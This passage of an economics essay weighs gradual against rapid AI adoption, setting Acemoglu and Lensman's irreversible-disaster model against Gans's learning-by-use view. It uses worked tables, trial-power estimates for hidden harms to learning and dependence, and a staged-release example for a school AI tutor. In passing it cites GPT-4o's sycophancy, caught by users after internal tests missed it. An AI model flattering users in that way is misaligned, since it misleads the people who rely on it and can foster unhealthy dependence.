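Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption assumes that society can learn about AI's harms without using it widely. In their model, each of many sectors can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case the sectors using it suffer damage and some cannot switch back.

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

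*N* − *O* > *m* × *λ* × *η* × [ *O* ÷ (*r* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − *N*) ÷ (*r* − *g*ₙ) ]

where *N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ their growth rates, and *r* the discount rate. *D* is the yearly damage after a disaster, which grows in line with *N*. The left-hand side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, *m* is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, *λ* the yearly rate at which the disaster then arrives, and *η* the chance that the sector is stuck when it does. The bracket is the loss to a sector that is stuck, made up of the old output it can no longer return to and the damage in excess of the new output.

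As years pass without a disaster, *m* falls and adoption becomes safer. Invented figures show how slow the process can be. Let the old technology produce 100 units a year and the new one 120, with growth rates of 1% and 2% and a discount rate of 5%. The technology has a 30% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of 10% a year. The best time to adopt then varies by sector:

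| Yearly damage after a disaster, at today's output | Adoption if the chance of being stuck is 50% | Adoption if the chance of being stuck is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | After 5 years | At once |
| 180 | After 10 years | At once |
| 360 | After 17 years | After 4 years |

Sectors where the damage would be small should adopt AI first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman show that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later, and that unregulated companies will adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. They prefer a tax set separately for each sector. If that isn't feasible, a government can still do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

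They find, surprisingly, that when a disaster would do a lot of damage, it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. In the middle row of the table, raising the new technology's growth rate from 2% to 4% nearly doubles the expected loss from adopting it today.

Gans instead assumes that society learns only from use. He generally favours adopting sooner, especially if adoption can be reversed. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper by Economic Policy, the journal that published it, says this inverts the precautionary argument.

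The two assumptions lead to very different waits. In the middle row of the table, a sector with a 50% chance of being stuck waits ten years, by which time the probability that the technology is disastrous has fallen from 30% to about 14%. If nobody learned during the delay, the probability would stay at 30%, and by the same formula the sector would wait about 42 years, until the new technology was so much better that the original risk was worth taking. Trying the technology somewhere would then be the only way to shorten the wait.

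Both assumptions fit some of the evidence. Ordinary users exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within a few days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. This supports Gans, although a test designed to look for sycophancy might have found it too. But OpenAI made two other discoveries without wide adoption. It found the Medicare incident by reading old records of an unreleased model, and it learned something about the dangers of gpt-oss before anyone outside the company had a copy.

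But both models make harm easier to see than it often is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone knows about the disaster the moment it arrives. Lowering *λ* delays the bad news only by making the disaster itself likely to arrive later, so it can't represent damage that starts on the first day and goes unrecognised for decades. With *λ* at 1% a year instead of 10%, the formula implies that the sector in the middle row should adopt at once, which would be right if the disaster were probably a long way off but wrong if the damage were immediate and hidden.

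Gans's conclusion also depends on harm being visible once people use the technology. In the earlier example of his model, full adoption was worthwhile up to a 66% probability of harm, because use always revealed whether the technology was harmful and society could then stop. If use revealed a harm only half the time, the limit would be 57%. If it revealed a harm one time in ten, the limit would be 51%, close to the 50% that applies when nobody can learn anything.

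Besides waiting or adopting, regulators can allow limited trials. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) argues for small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit them, rather than a pause. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either release a system at once or test it in a controlled setting, and use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what each one believes. Their policy works only if the test reveals something about those risks. OpenAI ran a small A/B test of GPT-4o before release, and the results favored going ahead.

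### Slow effects on skill and dependence

Acemoglu and Lensman give secondary schools as an example of a sector that may be unable to switch back. Once students use language models for their work, a school may not be able to stop them, even if it becomes clear that they are learning less. The harm would also develop slowly, and the most convenient measure could be misleading. Suppose students with an AI tool score 80 on assignments and students without one score 70, but in an exam without the tool, the first group scores 60 and the second still scores 70. A school that looked only at assignments would conclude that the tool was a success.

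A randomised trial with an unassisted examination at the end would avoid that mistake, but its power depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose the tool lowers unassisted scores by 2 points for each year of use, and students' scores typically vary by 15 points around the average (one standard deviation). For 80% power at the usual 5% false-positive rate, the trial needs these numbers of students:

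| Length of the trial | Difference in average scores | Students needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.15 points | About 149,000 |
| 1 year | 2 points | About 880 |
| 5 years | 10 points | About 35 |

A month-long trial of a few hundred students would almost certainly find no significant loss of skill, and its organisers could truthfully report that. The five-year trial is small and convincing, but a student who started it at 13 would be 18 before anyone had the result. Developers would also have replaced the tool several times by then, so people could dispute whether the result applied to the current one.

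Dependence is harder to study because the outcome of interest is whether people can stop. In a trial that asks one group to give up a chatbot, the people most attached to it are the most likely to drop out or secretly keep using it, so the remaining participants will make stopping look easier than it is. A trial that gives a chatbot to people who have never used one avoids this problem, but such people are getting rarer and may differ from those who chose to start. User ratings are no better a guide to dependence than they were to sycophancy. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o's return would have rated it highly, but their ratings could not have shown whether it was good for them.

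Comparing individuals who use AI with those who don't would miss some effects, because they reach both groups. If teachers set different homework because half the class uses AI, the other half gets that homework too. If people turn to chatbots instead of their friends, the friends lose company whether or not they use chatbots themselves. To detect such effects, researchers would have to compare whole schools or towns. A study of 100 schools with 1,000 students each would have 100,000 participants but only 100 independent groups, so it would have far less statistical power than a study comparing 100,000 individuals.

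### How fast to release

We can apply both economic models to a school system considering an AI tutor. Suppose, with invented figures and no discounting, that over the next 30 years the tutor would bring 10 units of benefit a year if it helps and do 10 units of harm a year if it damages learning. It has a 70% chance of helping. The government can give it to every school now, or give it to a randomly chosen fifth of schools for five years, compare them with the others and then decide for all. Assume that the comparison correctly shows whether the tutor helps or damages learning.

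| | Every school can give the tutor up | Half the schools that use it can't give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Release to every school, harm noticed after 2 years | 204 | 162 |
| Release to every school, harm noticed after 15 years | 165 | 142.5 |
| Staged release with a comparison | 179 | 171.5 |

On these figures, immediate release is best only if schools could give the tutor up (the first column) and people would notice harm within about ten years. Those are the conditions under which Gans favours speed. If half the schools would be stuck with the tutor, staged release is better however quickly people would notice harm, which is Acemoglu and Lensman's case for caution. Staged release is also better if schools could give the tutor up but harm would take 15 years to notice, because keeping some schools without the tutor lets people discover the harm a decade sooner.

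A provider can reverse a change in a chatbot's tone in a day, and users can judge it in a few conversations, so a fast release after reasonable tests seems right, provided that somebody monitors more than user approval. A tool that students will use throughout their education calls for a slower release with a comparison group, even if every school could in principle stop using it. An open-weight model resembles the cases in the second column whatever its effects, because copies stay in use even after the developer decides to withdraw it.

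The staged release loses its advantage if the comparison fails. A government could choose the fifth of schools at random and still learn little if students elsewhere used the same tutor at home. The best time to set up the comparison is therefore before the tool's general release, while some students still don't have it.
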